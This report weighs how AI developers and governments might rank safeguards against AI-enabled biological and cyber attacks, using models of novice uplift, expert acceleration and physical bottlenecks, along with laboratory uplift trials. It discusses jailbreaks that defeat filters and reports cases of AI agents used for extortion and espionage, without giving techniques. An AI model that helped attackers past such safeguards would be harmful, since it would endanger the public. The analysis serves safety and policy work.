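# Ranking AI Misuse Safeguards When Rival Models of the Threat Disagree

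## Why the best safeguard depends on how AI would enable an attack

A safeguard against AI misuse is a measure meant to reduce the misuse or the harm it does. AI companies build some safeguards into their products, such as filters that refuse dangerous requests. They can also vet users by checking who they are and why they need a capability before granting it. Other safeguards have little to do with AI. For example, firms that sell made-to-order DNA can screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. Filters block honest researchers and vetting takes staff time, so developers and governments have to decide which measure to strengthen first.

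The best safeguard depends on how AI would help an attacker, and people who study the question disagree about that. For example, two advisers to an AI company might both worry about biological weapons but want different safeguards. The first thinks the danger comes from a large number of people who would like to kill on a huge scale but don't know how. She wants a filter that refuses dangerous requests, because a novice would need help with almost every step, and each question is a chance to refuse. The second thinks the danger comes from a handful of trained biologists. He expects them to ask few questions, worded like ordinary research, and doubts that a filter could catch those without also blocking a lot of legitimate biology. He wants the company to vet users, because it would have to tell dangerous users from harmless ones by who they are.

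Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a February assessment of the dangers from the company's Claude models, describes filters designed on an assumption close to the first adviser's, that a non-expert would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore worries most about jailbreaks, meaning tricks for getting past a filter, that keep working from question to question, and less about those that work only briefly. But a brief lapse might be enough for a specialist stuck on a single step.

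### Three accounts of what AI adds

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the resources they would have had without it. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, even if its answer looks alarming. Three accounts of the threat differ over who gets the uplift and whether it makes an attack more likely. Each account is a model in the scientific sense, meaning a simplified picture of causes, not an AI model.

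In the novice-uplift model, AI adds risk mainly by enabling many people with little skill to carry out a known attack. For example, a chatbot might spend months coaching a man with a science degree, a grievance and no experience of growing microbes as he tries to produce a pathogen that specialists already know how to make.

In the expert-acceleration model, AI adds risk mainly by helping a few skilled people or teams work faster or do something new. A disgruntled virology postdoc, the example in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, already has the training and perhaps the laboratory. They might use AI for the parts of the work outside their specialty.

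In the physical-bottleneck model, AI adds little risk because the obstacle is a physical step that AI does not make easier. For example, an attacker might get a flawless written protocol, but his cultures would keep dying because nobody has taught him to handle them. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) come close to this account in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the studies then available, stressed that information is only an early step toward an attack, and cited estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

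Anyone who accepts the physical-bottleneck model may not want to start with an AI safeguard. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the vast majority of what people should do about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agreed. DNA screening is an obvious candidate because it applies at the point where a digital design becomes physical material.

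A person can believe more than one account. In an essay that Transformer quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears both that AI will give intelligence to malicious people of average ability, of whom there may be many, and that it will let people with expertise cause destruction on a larger scale than before. These fears are consistent, but holding both doesn't settle which safeguard should get the next million dollars.

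### Doubt about numbers and doubt about causes

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number in a model whose structure is taken as given, such as how many novices would attempt an attack in a year or what share of them a filter would stop. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which causes and steps belong in the model and how they connect. Batalis raised a structural doubt when she pointed out to Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple dozen biological attacks in history. That is too few to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else has held people back.

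Treating both kinds of doubt alike and widening the error bars does not work, and the example below shows why. Its numbers are invented, and a "unit" measures expected yearly harm on any scale the analyst chooses.

| Model (invented numbers) | Harm AI adds | Harm the filter averts | Harm vetting averts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice-uplift | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Expert-acceleration | 60 | 6 | 30 |
| Physical-bottleneck | 5 | 2 | 1 |

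An analyst who accepts the novice-uplift model may have little idea how many novices would try an attack. If she replaces the invented 100 with a range from 20 to 500, the filter still removes half the harm and vetting still removes a tenth. The filter therefore averts five times as much harm as vetting, however wide she made the range. In the expert-acceleration model, vetting averts five times as much harm as the filter, and the number of attackers doesn't affect that ranking either.

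Error bars on how well the safeguards work can affect the ranking more. If the filter might remove only a twentieth of the harm from novices, vetting could rank above it even in the novice-uplift model. But that would be because the filter lets too much through, which testers can check, and the analyst would still be assuming that novices are the danger.

If she instead pooled the first two models into one wide range for each safeguard, she would hide the fact that vetting does badly where the filter does well. The filter would avert between 6 and 50 invented units, and vetting between 10 and 30. The midpoints, 28 and 20, make the filter look slightly better, with a lot of uncertainty, but neither model yields either midpoint. The wide ranges are also a poor guide to which research would help. A better count of would-be attackers would narrow them without helping her choose, whereas evidence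 about who gains from AI could settle the choice.

### Both accounts in the developers' policies

The big developers' safety policies address both novices and experts. They set separate capability thresholds (levels of ability at which an AI model needs stronger protections) that correspond fairly closely to the novice-uplift and expert-acceleration threat models.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has one threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons and one for novel ones. Anthropic's system cards call the corresponding capabilities CB-1 and CB-2. An AI model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human expertise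 that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of that kind. That means a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programs, could use the model to do from start to finish what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must have the potential to cause harm comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse.

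Anthropic (2026) adopted the current CB-2 wording in May, explaining in a change log that it wanted the threshold to track the threat of concern better. In February, the company had described that threat as moderately resourced groups causing damage far beyond COVID-19. The new definition sets a lower bar for damage and centers on the scarcity of experts. The second change is structural because it concerns what stands in an attacker's way, so no error bar around the February description would have covered it.

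OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar pair of capability levels. An AI model has High biological capability if it gives novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would give them. A model has Critical capability if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the gravest class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A model also has Critical capability if it can work laboratory tools and equipment well enough to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. This second criterion is less about whether the model helps novices or experts than about whether it removes the physical bottleneck. The framework requires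 OpenAI to have robust safeguards before releasing a model with High capability, and to halt further development at Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

These definitions may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 17, still used the two biological levels, with separate evaluations for High and Critical.

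Both companies tie low skill to known weapons and high skill to new ones, which leaves out skilled teams that could use AI to make a known weapon sooner. Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5. It judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, and called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. An AI model can therefore help experts considerably before it crosses the threshold written with them in mind. Anthropic reached the same CB-1 and CB-2 findings for the later Mythos 5.1, and it gives only vetted people and organizations direct access to that model.

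Filters are also less closely matched to novices than the two advisers suggested. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5 because sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and because several states probably run weapons programs that AI could accelerate. A filter that broad does block expert attackers, but it also blocks legitimate biologists, so someone has to vet users to decide who is exempt. As early as February, Anthropic had provided for up to 10,000 exemptions from its filters at a single life sciences company.

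### The argument over emphasis

Earlier literature also distinguishes wider access from worse weapons. Peppin and colleagues found in 2024 that most published work followed one of two threat models, which sort the danger by type of software. In one, chatbots give people access to information, which extends a worry biosecurity researchers already had. In the other, biological design tools, specialized AI systems that predict or design molecules such as proteins, help create new biological agents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) sorts the danger by effect. It covers a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 specialists, where participants spoke of AI lowering barriers for more people and increasing what sophisticated actors can do. The report labels these effects "diffusion" and "amplification". Some participants cautioned that tacit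 knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing, still constrains biology. Sorting by effect is probably the more durable scheme, because the types of software may merge. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects AI agents to operate the design tools on a user's behalf, and one product could then serve both novices and experts.

Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay for TIME, that the two accounts don't get equal attention. They say the field relies too heavily on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" model and leaves states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. They also object to the narrow choice of weapon. Making a chemical weapon or an explosive involves different steps from making a virus, so a safety test for one cannot replace a test for the other.

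Anthropic's report from the same month partly supports them. It lists four safeguards against known weapons: filters, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, vetting of exempted users, and controls against theft of the AI models. The only safeguard it lists against novel weapons is continued monitoring of what the models can do. The company also put pandemic agents ahead of chemical weapons, reasoning that an attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which gives the authorities chances to notice. The broad filter on Fable 5, which came later, partly addresses the complaint about neglected actors.

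The counterargument in favor of the novice-uplift model is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million would kill millions if given the means. That would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the 200,000 people with a biology doctorate. For the two groups to pose equal risk, the average ill-intentioned expert would have to be 1,500 times as dangerous as the average ill-intentioned novice, through a higher chance of success or a deadlier weapon.

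That may be less than it sounds. If novices nearly always fail at the laboratory bench, as the physical-bottleneck model holds, their odds of success could easily be thousands of times lower. The head count also leaves out some of the actors Hersman and Nelson have in mind, because a state program recruits its scientists and doesn't depend on the one in a million who becomes murderous. And AI systems would be able to get a half-trained person past the one step that had stopped them some time before any system could guide a beginner through the whole process. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

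Still, novices' poor record is weak evidence of how they would do with AI coaching, because under the novice-uplift model, AI would improve their odds. The key quantity is the chance that each attempt succeeds, with and without AI, which uplift trials try to measure.

### Three ways to choose

A developer or government that must act before anyone settles which threat model is right has three options. It can weight each model by how probable it seems and pick the safeguard with the greatest average benefit. It can rank the safeguards separately under each model and show decision-makers where the rankings disagree. Or it can pick a robust safeguard, one that performs acceptably under every model even if it ranks first under none.

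## Writing the rival accounts down as causal models

A causal model of an attack lists the steps between someone's decision to do harm and the harm itself, and assigns a number to each step. Anyone who writes an account this way has to say which steps AI makes easier, and for whom. People were arguing about what novices could do long before chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) listed "myths" of its field, including the idea that do-it-yourself biology could give terrorists the knowledge and tools they lacked, and traced that worry back to a 2003 article.

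### From an argument to a table

An analyst should start with the decision, because it determines how much detail the models need. The AI company in the running example has to choose between a stronger filter and stricter vetting, so each model needs at least one number that the filter would change and one that vetting would change. The company also has to use the same measure of harm in every model. Either deaths or dollars would work, but the company couldn't compare a model that uses deaths with one that uses dollars.

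The analyst next lists the types of attacker and the steps they must complete. Two groups need separate columns if they differ in size, in how often they try or in how often they succeed, or if a safeguard would affect them differently. Each step should be one at which some attackers fail. Splitting a step in two doesn't change the estimate if the two new success rates multiply to the old one. But if an analyst gives every step a 50% chance of success and then adds three more steps, the estimated chance that an attack succeeds falls to an eighth of what it was, without any new evidence.

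The analyst then marks the steps that AI changes for each type of attacker. The rival accounts disagree about which steps these are. Finally, she writes down something she would expect to observe if one account were right but not if the others were.

The arithmetic that joins these pieces is the risk chain, a model in which an attack succeeds only if every one of several steps succeeds:

**expected yearly attacks = sum over actor types of (number of people × yearly rate of trying × product of step success rates)**

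Multiplying each type's successful attacks by the average harm of an attack gives the expected yearly harm. Here is a chain for the running example without AI, in which all the numbers are invented.

| Without AI (invented numbers) | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Attempts per million people a year | 1 | 10 |
| Attempts a year | 10 | 1 |
| Planning succeeds | 10% | 40% |
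| Laboratory work succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Release succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Yearly harm, at 1,000 units an attack | 5 | 20 |

Each account changes different cells. To keep the sums short, AI helps only one group in each model.

| Model (invented numbers) | What AI changes | That group's yearly harm with AI | Harm AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice-uplift | Novices' planning rises to 20%, laboratory work to 10.5% | 105 | 100 |
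| Expert-acceleration | Experts' planning rises to 80%, laboratory work to 20% | 80 | 60 |
| Physical-bottleneck | Novices' planning rises to 20%, laboratory work stays at 1% | 10 | 5 |

The last column matches the invented figures used earlier for the harm AI adds. The novice-uplift and physical-bottleneck models differ in only one cell, novices' success at laboratory work. Each model's predictions follow from its cells. If the novice-uplift model is right, novices with AI should finish laboratory tasks about ten times as often as novices without it. If the physical-bottleneck model is right, novices with AI should write better plans but fail at laboratory work as often as those without it. If the expert-acceleration model is right, a trial that recruits only novices will show no effect, because the gain goes to trained people.

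### Why long chains favor strong attackers

Multiplying the success rates of an attack's steps reduces weak attackers' chances much more than strong ones'. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a general model of biological risk on this fact. They assumed that attackers' resources, which they call power, follow a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones, and the number falls by a constant factor for every tenfold rise in resources. They also assumed that an actor's chance of completing a step follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. It stays near zero while the actor's resources are far below what the step demands, climbs steeply around that level, and flattens out close to certainty.

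To see how these assumptions interact, suppose there are 1,000 weak actors, each with a 10% chance of succeeding at every step, and one strong actor with a 90% chance.

| Steps in the chain (made-up case) | Expected successes, 1,000 weak actors | Expected successes, one strong actor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.81 |

With five steps, a successful attack is about 59 times as likely to come from the strong actor as from all the weak actors combined. With three steps, it is more likely to come from the weak actors, because removing each step multiplies their successes by ten and barely increases the strong actor's.

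The same thing happens with a continuous range of actors. Suppose the number of actors with resources x falls off as x^(−a), and that, below the level a step requires, the chance of completing it grows as x^k. With n equally hard steps, the number of successes from actors with resources x then varies as x^(nk − a). If nk is greater than a, successes rise with resources up to the required level and strong actors dominate, while weak actors dominate if nk is smaller than a. For example, with a = 2 and k = 0.6, strong actors dominate when there are four or more steps, and weak actors when there are three or fewer.

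Sandberg and Nelson also conclude that a biological attack, if one happened, would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But weak actors can quickly become the likelier perpetrators as the number of necessary steps falls. When the steps are unequal in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most. So one structure can produce both the novice-uplift and expert-acceleration models. An AI system that completes whole steps for its user shifts the danger toward novices, because fewer steps remain. If several hard steps remain, experts are still the main danger, even if the system helps everybody a little.

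The argument has gaps that matter for choosing safeguards. It addresses who would probably be behind an attack if one occurred, but a company also needs to know how likely an attack is. Powerful actors also aren't necessarily willing to attack. States have the most resources but may have the least reason to release something that could spread back across their own borders, so the model needs a separate rate of attempts for each type of actor.

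The weakest assumption is probably that the steps are independent. People who succeed at one difficult laboratory task tend to be good at the next one too. In the made-up case, 1,000 weak actors facing four independent steps produce 0.1 expected successes. If the same talented tenth of them passed every step, they would produce 100. The true number must be somewhere between the two, so a long chain stops fewer novices than multiplying the steps' pass rates suggests.

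### One step that dwarfs the others

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, thinks one step is so hard that the others hardly matter. He argues that an engineered agent capable of causing a global catastrophe must spread by itself, be new to the people defending against it, and be developed, like other technologies, through repeated rounds of designing, building, testing and learning.

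In Montague's view, the obstacle is finding out whether a new agent would spread. He estimates that spread depends at least 99% on the environment the agent enters, which is vastly more complicated than the agent. Nobody can calculate spread from the design, so a developer has to test for it again after every change. Montague estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He thinks AI doesn't help, because more intelligence can't supply the missing data about the outside world.

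This is a physical-bottleneck model that applies to experts as well as novices. It rules out lone attackers and small groups, who couldn't pay for the rounds of testing, and well-meaning scientists, who wouldn't go through so many by accident. States could afford the testing, but Montague says they broadly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves ideological organizations large enough to fund a program and small enough to escape notice. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin.

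Based on that list, he would put less effort into access controls such as DNA screening and more into intelligence gathering. An organization that has the resources to test spread can also get around access controls, but a large testing program leaves traces. He would even prefer that malicious groups buy from legitimate suppliers, where investigators can notice them. Vetting users and filtering chatbots are also access controls, so by the same reasoning neither would be the top priority.

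The reasoning is good, but it supports a narrower claim than the conclusion. Montague excludes known agents by definition, so he counts someone who uses one as a biological actor but not a biotechnological one. He expects defenders to do better against a disease they understand, though he grants that known agents can still be dangerous. The novice-uplift model is about known attacks, so it could hold even if his argument is entirely right. He also makes an exception for agriculture, where uniform fields and herds make spread much easier to test.

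The size of the obstacle is another weak point. Montague argues for it from general features of ecosystems and technology, and no measurement supports the factor of tens of thousands. An attacker might also skip the testing. Montague replies that an untested new agent would probably fail to spread at all. That may be true, but an attacker who skipped the testing would still have a small chance of success.

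Montague also presents his model as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who by his summary held that lone biohackers and disgruntled students pose most of the danger. But they write in their abstract that the likely perpetrator is powerful unless the chain of steps becomes short, which is nearly the reverse. Since they also conclude that the hardest step limits everyone, Montague's model is better seen as a special case of theirs in which one step is extremely hard. The disagreement is over whether the attacks that matter include such a step.

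### Righetti's six numbers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers on a chain of this kind for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance. He considered only virus attacks that would kill more than 10,000 people, carried out by individuals or groups of up to five without the backing of a state or terrorist organization. Many of the specialists he interviewed told him that several imperfect layers of defense each stop some attackers, and that no single hard step blocks every attempt. This directly challenges Montague, at least for known viruses.

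The model multiplies six quantities. The first three are the number of people with relevant education and money (A), the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory (L), and the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles outside it, such as detection (O). Their product is the number of people able to attack. The fourth is the yearly rate at which these people would try to attack (R). The last two are the chance that a release grows into an epidemic (E) and the deaths if it does (D). Righetti makes the estimates separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

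He then asks what would change if AI became a good coach for both laboratory work and planning. Part of his definition is that, in a trial, the share of the science graduates who complete a demanding virology task would have to be 10 percentage points higher with AI than without it. The table gives his central values. He does not report the shares, which we calculated from those values.

| Righetti's central values | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
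|---|---|---|---|
| People able to attack, baseline | 22,000 | 100,000 | 49,000 |
| Yearly rate of trying, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Share of attempts by able people (our arithmetic) | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Growth in capability with an AI coach | 2 times | 11 times | 10 times |
| Yearly rate of trying with an AI coach, per million | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Share of attempts with an AI coach (our arithmetic) | 15% | 74% | 11% |

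At baseline, science graduates able to attack outnumber able PhDs by more than four to one, but each PhD is ten times as likely to try, so PhDs account for about two thirds of the attempts. With the AI coach, their share falls to about 15%. Most of that fall comes from changes in who is able to attack, since the PhDs' share would still drop to about 26% if AI changed nobody's willingness to try. The rest of the fall comes from Righetti's assumption that people outside the PhD group would try twice as often once they knew AI made success more likely.

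The scenario assumes that AI helps novices more, by giving the graduates an elevenfold gain and the PhDs a twofold one, so its result is not evidence for that claim. The number of attempts by PhDs also doubles, even as their share shrinks, so a safeguard aimed at experts would have more to prevent than before.

These central values don't reproduce the report's headline figures, which come from simulations that draw each quantity from a wide range. The baseline row adds up to 171,000 people able to attack, while the simulated median is 89,000. With the AI coach, the sum is about 1.6 million and the simulated median is 981,000. Skewed ranges can easily cause gaps this large. In the simulations, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%.

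One row of the summary tables is labeled as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the model uses it as the share who get through. The row gives 67% for PhDs. Earlier in the report, Righetti gives nearly the same figures as success rates and argues that PhDs would find the practical obstacles easier. His estimate of 22,000 able PhDs also requires about 65% of the 33,000 who succeed in the laboratory to get past those obstacles. An analyst who reused the model and took the label literally would treat PhDs as the group most often stopped, and would badly misjudge the effect of a safeguard at that step.

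Righetti uses judgment to handle two of the difficulties with simple chains. He raises novices' odds of getting past the practical obstacles because anyone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually capable. He also lets persistence affect laboratory success. He estimates that of those who put in a month's effort, about 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. Forecasters, however, expected most of the science graduates' successes to come from people who kept at it for at least a year. To add many successful novices, an AI coach would therefore have to help people succeed who would otherwise have quit within months.

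Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model. Their baseline estimates were close to Righetti's, but they had read his draft, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. They differed from him more on the effect of the coach. With it, the specialists' median estimate of the number of people able to attack rose from 75,000 to 350,000, a little under fivefold, while Righetti's rose elevenfold. Even people who accept the model's structure disagree about how much AI would help.

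### When one model contains another

Some disputes about structure turn into disputes about a number once the model is large enough. In statistics, a smaller model is nested in a larger one if fixing some of the larger model's parameters produces the smaller one. In the invented example, the physical-bottleneck model is nested in the novice-uplift model. If the novices' laboratory success rate with AI is set to 1%, AI adds 5 units of harm, and if it is set to 10.5%, AI adds 100. Each value in between gives an intermediate model. At 5%, for instance, AI adds 45 units.

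Righetti's model can represent simple versions of all three accounts in the same way. His AI-coach scenario is a novice-uplift model. Leaving everyone's laboratory success unchanged gives a physical-bottleneck model. Doubling only the PhDs' success gives an expert-acceleration model, in which their share of attempts rises from 65% to about 79%, again by our arithmetic. The model can also represent Montague's objection. Righetti puts the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic at about 20%, with a range from 10% to 40%, but someone who thinks untested agents almost never spread could enter a much smaller number for new viruses.

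Nesting is useful because it helps the disputants see what to measure. But if the analyst gives the new parameter one smooth range, that hides the disagreement, as the pooled ranges for the filter and vetting did. In a survey Righetti drew on, experts and forecasters split into two camps over whether a design capable of causing an epidemic already exists. An analyst can keep the single larger model, but the distribution for that parameter needs two peaks, one for each camp.

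Other disputes don't fit inside the larger model unless someone changes its structure. Changing Righetti's six numbers can't produce a state weapons program, because his model doesn't include states as actors. The part of the expert-acceleration model about doing something new fits only partly. In a further scenario, Righetti lets AI help attackers find more dangerous viruses, which raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, but he applies the change to every type of attacker. A model of experts inventing weapons would have to give that help to experts first.

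Some of the missing pieces are links between quantities already in the model. A plain chain treats willingness to try as fixed, but success and willingness may well rise together. Righetti tested this for science graduates. Raising only their laboratory success, to 10%, kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their rate of trying, to one in a million, kept them below 33,000. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000 a year. With an arrow from capability to willingness, the model would combine the two changes automatically, so the analyst would not have to remember to do it.

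### Attacker skill in the cyber models

Cybersecurity researchers have extended the idea of drawing in such links with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow means that one quantity affects the probabilities of another. A risk chain is a very simple Bayesian network.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such networks at the research organization SaferAI. Each covers one kind of attack, from phishing to espionage, and estimates the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the product of the success rates of the necessary stages, each conditional on the stage before it. The networks represent AI's ability by its scores on two hacking tests, which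 affect the other quantities. Since one score can affect several stages, the networks capture some of the dependence between stages that a plain chain leaves out.

The researchers distinguish three ways techniques can combine within a stage. Suppose two techniques each work half the time, independently. If the attacker needs both, the stage succeeds 25% of the time. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it succeeds 75% of the time. If the attacker can try only one, it succeeds 50% of the time. A safeguard that completely blocks one technique ends the attack in the first case. In the second, it only cuts the stage's success rate from 75% to 50%. In the third, an attacker who knows about the block can switch to the other technique and still succeed 50% of the time.

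Murray and colleagues fix the attacker's skill in each network, on a scale that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In these networks, AI can make hobbyists more numerous or more successful at phishing, but it can't raise them to a higher skill level. Two pairs of networks test something close to that by sending attackers of the same skill against a small target and a large one. But the researchers dropped combinations they thought unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. That is reasonable when describing today's risk, but it removes the case that a believer in novice uplift would most want to examine. They acknowledge that if nobody carries out a type of attack today, the baseline is zero and no multiplier will raise it.

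In their results, AI at the level of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by hobbyists, but otherwise neither novices nor experts consistently gained more. This evidence is weak because human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts estimated it for the other eight. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase. The AI systems are also a year out of date.

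Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model's cyber risk becomes intolerable, with phishing as their case study. They doubt that analysts can still infer an attacker's skill from the sophistication of an attack, because AI can supply the expertise. They begin with two cases from 2025. In the first, which looks like novice uplift, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. In the second, which looks like expert acceleration, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

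The company thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected also mix the two accounts. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker. Microsoft's highest level applies if a model helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major vulnerabilities or lets a well-resourced expert develop new strategies against hardened targets. Someone who knew only that a model had crossed Microsoft's threshold could not tell which safeguard to strengthen.

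A better model could give skill its own node, with an arrow to it from AI capability. People could then move up a level when AI improved, and the model would calculate how many hobbyists could mount a professional attack. The novice-uplift and expert-acceleration models would fit into a single network, differing in the strength of that arrow at each level of skill. Someone would have to estimate those strengths, though, and there is little data on any of them.

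### Faults to look for

A reviewer who receives a set of finished models should first check for duplicates. Two models may describe different threats, such as a chatbot that coaches novices and software that writes their protocols, but change the same cells by similar amounts. They should then be treated as one model for ranking safeguards, unless a safeguard would stop the chatbot but miss the software. Murray and colleagues removed near-identical scenarios to save effort. A stronger reason to remove duplicates before averaging is that a view that appears twice would count twice.

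A missing mechanism is harder to spot. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) includes an estimate that extends the statistical pattern of deaths in past attacks to much larger ones. This may give a rough idea of the total risk, but it doesn't model the steps of an attack that a filter or a vetting program could block. The SaferAI networks model many steps, but they assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities and that defenders don't respond. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the AI's safeguards. Without it, the networks can't compare a filter with vetting, since both work by denying access.

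Models can also describe different causes but predict the same total harm. Suppose a critic of the novice-uplift model in the invented example thinks AI leaves laboratory success at 1% but inspires more novices to try, raising attempts from 10 a year to 105. With planning success at 20%, AI again adds 100 units of harm. A record of total harm could not distinguish the two versions, but a laboratory trial or a count of attempts could.

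The same check applies to the three main models. Including attacks by the group that AI doesn't help, the invented numbers imply an average of 0.125 successful attacks a year under novice uplift, 0.085 under expert acceleration and 0.03 under the physical bottleneck. If attacks occur independently, the chance of a year with none is 88%, 92% or 97%, respectively. Supporters of all three models would expect a year without a successful attack, so seeing one would give them almost no evidence about which model is right.

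## Testing the models against evidence

Successful attacks are too rare to show which threat model is right, so researchers test the steps that come before a successful attack. They have given novices AI for laboratory and computer tasks, compared plans that experts wrote with and without AI, and asked forecasters how much the results should matter. Companies have also published cases of misuse from their own records. The table shows what each threat model predicts in the simplified version of the running example, where AI helps only one group.

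| Evidence | Novice-uplift | Expert-acceleration | Physical-bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices in a laboratory | Far more succeed with AI | No change | No change |
| Novices at a computer | Large gain | No change | Large gain |
| Experts' written plans | Little gain | Large gain | Some gain at most |
| Experts in a laboratory | Little gain | Large gain | No change |
| Misuse cases | Many beginners who need help with every step | A few trained people who need help with hard steps | Plans that lead to nothing physical |

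A laboratory trial of novices can provide evidence against the novice-uplift model, but it can't distinguish between the other two models. That would require a laboratory trial of experts.

### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory test so far, and the AI evaluation group METR took part. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had by early 2025 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work.

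*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

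Participants attempted three core tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
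| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring liquids (preliminary task) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Measuring RNA (extra task) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Only nine people finished all three core tasks: four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without it. The confidence interval is therefore very wide. The data are compatible with AI having cut the success rate to a quarter or having multiplied it by more than two and a half.

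The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture and 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical one by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

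This is good evidence against a strong novice-uplift model, at least for the AI of mid-2025. In the running example, AI multiplies novices' laboratory success by about ten under that model, which is far outside both ranges. The AI also fell short of the coach in the scenario by Righetti, a senior author of the trial. That coach would have to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, but the observed change was a fall of 1.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 9.9 to a rise of 6.9. The comparison is loose because Righetti's definition concerns science graduates, and most participants hadn't yet earned a degree.

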